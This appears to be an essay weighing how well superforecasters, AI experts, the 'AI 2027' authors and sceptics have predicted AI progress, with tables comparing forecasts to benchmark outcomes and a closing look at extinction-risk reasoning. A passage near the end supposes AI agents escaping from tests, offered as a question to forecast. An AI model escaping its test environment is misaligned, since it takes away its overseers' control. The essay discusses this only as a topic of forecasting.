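| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
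| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but these four results are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. All four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who foresaw that improvement would have been right about all of them.

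The experts may also have expected technology in general to advance quickly. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated carbon capture, the experts by more. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly will sometimes be right about one of them. But the people who answered as experts on hydrogen weren't the AI experts, so this suggests a fault of specialists more than of Silicon Valley.

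Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal.

The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their beliefs about the long run. People who forecast the short-term questions well were neither more nor less worried about extinction than people who did badly. This is partly because 38 questions are too few to reliably separate good forecasters from lucky ones. Still, neither people who fear AI nor people who don't can cite the tournament as evidence that better forecasters agree with them.

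Forecasters have continued to expect too little from AI. The institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but Benjamin Todd found that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which steers people towards work on AI risk, but he also checked his own predictions. He found that those from March 2025, which many people had called hype, were too cautious.

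### Young, worried and mostly right about the tests

A survey by the website AI Digest comes closest to testing the people critics describe. It collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from 421 of the site's readers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls them junior, and about 85 per cent had at most five years' experience in AI, if any. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI describes this combination of views as fairly common in the AI safety community.

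| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems solved (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software problems solved (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks completed (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking challenges completed (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
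| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

If these forecasters were exaggerating AI's progress, their guesses should have been too high. They were too high for the software problems, but too low for computer tasks, hacking and revenue. The forecasters also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological and similar weapons to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. OpenAI sets that rating itself and may have been cautious, but a group that habitually exaggerated danger would probably have given a higher chance.

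The forecasters' worst overestimate was of how many other people would come to share their concern. They expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem to grow roughly fivefold from about 0.4 per cent, but it hardly moved. People who talk mostly to one another could easily make this mistake.

The survey doesn't show that individual members were well calibrated, because the median can be accurate even when half the members guess far too high and the other half far too low. The questions also covered only one year, and the volunteers probably followed AI more closely than most people who worry about AI risk do.

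### How "AI 2027" has done

The AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027" described month by month how AI might automate AI research, which made it unusually easy to check. In February 2026 the project graded the scenario itself in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It estimated that real-world progress, where it could be measured, was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that speed, something the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months.

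AI 2027 predicted that AI would solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted, while its revenue of about $20 billion a year slightly beat the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at the time, and one of the graphs published with it contained an error. Most of its descriptions held up, including its account of few people using personal assistants and many using coding agents.

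People who grade themselves can choose a flattering method. Here the writers could choose among several averages, some of which gave 75 or 84 per cent. They preferred the lower figure because nearly half the individual predictions concerned computing power, which they thought would otherwise count too heavily. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported the result as roughly two-thirds of the expected pace and said the writers had moved their forecast for human-level AI back to between 2029 and 2032.

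In July they added a note raising the estimate to about 75 per cent, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. Some of the increase may come from a change of method, because the August version left out expired predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025. The writers said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, although they suspected they had picked a poor measure of it. They had also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

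Daniel Kokotajlo's older record is similar. In 2021 he wrote a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like", and *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by another writer, graded its predictions for 2022 to 2024. Of 35 predictions, 19 were completely right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that was completely right fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. His errors included expecting America to restrict chip exports to China later than it did and predicting a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

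The 2021 forecast should count for somewhat less because people remember it for having turned out well. Many others wrote about the future of AI that year, and hardly anybody goes back to check the forecasts that failed. "AI 2027" is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone knew the results.

Counting correct predictions also can't measure calibration unless the forecaster gave probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, grades its own predictions and has recorded 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Its hit rate of 48 per cent would be poor for a forecaster who claimed to be 90 per cent sure of each prediction, but excellent for one trying to name long shots.

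In 2025 the "AI 2027" team moved its predicted dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that between January and April Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A much larger change came on 10 November, after METR, the nonprofit that tests advanced models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase.

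In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, AI is already speeding up research by as much as the scenario forecast for five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent. They all now think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down.

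A critic can reasonably ask why anyone should trust a model whose forecast was so far off. Changing one's mind after strong evidence is good practice, but a group that moves its dates by a year or more after a single report can't have known much about them beforehand. METR's figure is also rough, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi, who shares the fear, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below a half and worries that some people are overreacting. This evidence suggests that the forecasters have been too sure of their dates, though their latest mistake was to expect too little progress.

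### What sceptics got wrong

Steven Pinker's doubts about exponential improvement look weaker in hindsight, and other sceptics have made more specific claims that turned out to be wrong. In early 2022 Yann LeCun said that no model trained only on text, not even "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object.

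The economist Bryan Caplan was well known for winning public bets. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT one of his exams, and it got a D. He then bet that no AI would get As on at least five out of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the first exam about two months later.

Professional forecasters have had similar surprises. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made predictions in mid-January, and by early March its forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too cautious. In August 2026 another forecaster withdrew his year-old claim that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that he now thinks the models are close, though he has since worked with a company that makes them.

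Worried experts have underestimated AI too. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote an influential report on when AI might transform the world. A passage by Scott Alexander, quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, says that she was close on spending and the price of computing, but that she assumed better methods would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the real figure was nearer 200 per cent. Over five years, the rate she assumed compounds to about a 4-fold improvement, compared with about 240-fold at 200 per cent.

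Sceptics have done better at predicting how people use AI. At the start of 2025, Gary Marcus predicted that companies would hype AI agents all year and that the agents would remain unreliable outside narrow uses. He was largely right about shopping and travel, but much less so about programming. Believers made several of their worst errors on similar questions, about public opinion, propaganda and the Chinese government. Their record suggests that technical people may understand machines better than institutions, which is close to what many critics say.

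### From progress to extinction

An accurate forecast of how quickly AI improves is only part of an accurate estimate of extinction risk. The risk by 2100 is roughly the chance that somebody builds an AI capable of killing everyone, multiplied by the chance that it then does so. Forecasts of test scores mostly help estimate the first chance.

A superforecaster in the tournament could have reached 0.38 per cent by giving such an AI a 40 per cent chance of existing by 2100 and, if it existed, a chance of just under 1 per cent of causing extinction. An expert could have reached 3 per cent from chances of 60 per cent and 5 per cent. If both became certain that the AI was coming, the superforecaster's estimate would rise to about 1 per cent and the expert's to 5 per cent. They would then agree about progress, but the expert's estimate would still be about five times as high.

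The two numbers are partly linked. If AI improves faster, researchers have less time to learn to control it and governments have less time to react, so a sceptic who was wrong about speed has some reason to raise the second number too. How much to raise it depends on how hard AI is to control, which test scores don't measure.

Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, took the other side of Caplan's bet. He correctly expected AI to improve quickly, but he thinks the case for doom is unfalsifiable. Kokotajlo also predicted AI's progress well and disagrees with him, so success at such predictions doesn't make someone an authority on extinction.

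A reader of the "AI 2027" grading complained that its predictions about revenue and test results could be scored, but that nobody can score a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Even an accident that people survived wouldn't settle the matter, since one side would call it a warning and the other would say that people had coped.

Bets can't settle it in the usual way either, because nobody could collect after human extinction. Caplan and Yudkowsky got round this in 2017 by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. Such a bet shows what odds people will accept on their beliefs, but the only result anyone could observe is the pessimist losing.

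Forecasts of intermediate events would be more informative. Forecasters could estimate the probability that a company's agents will escape from a test again, that the company will notice before its victim does, or that a government will stop a training run. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that such questions can have answers. They also cover both the institutions that believers have misjudged and the machines that sceptics have misjudged.

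The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and the experts gave it 9 per cent. If the November forecast from Kokotajlo and his colleagues is right, companies will have built AI that can replace their own researchers about three years before these questions resolve.
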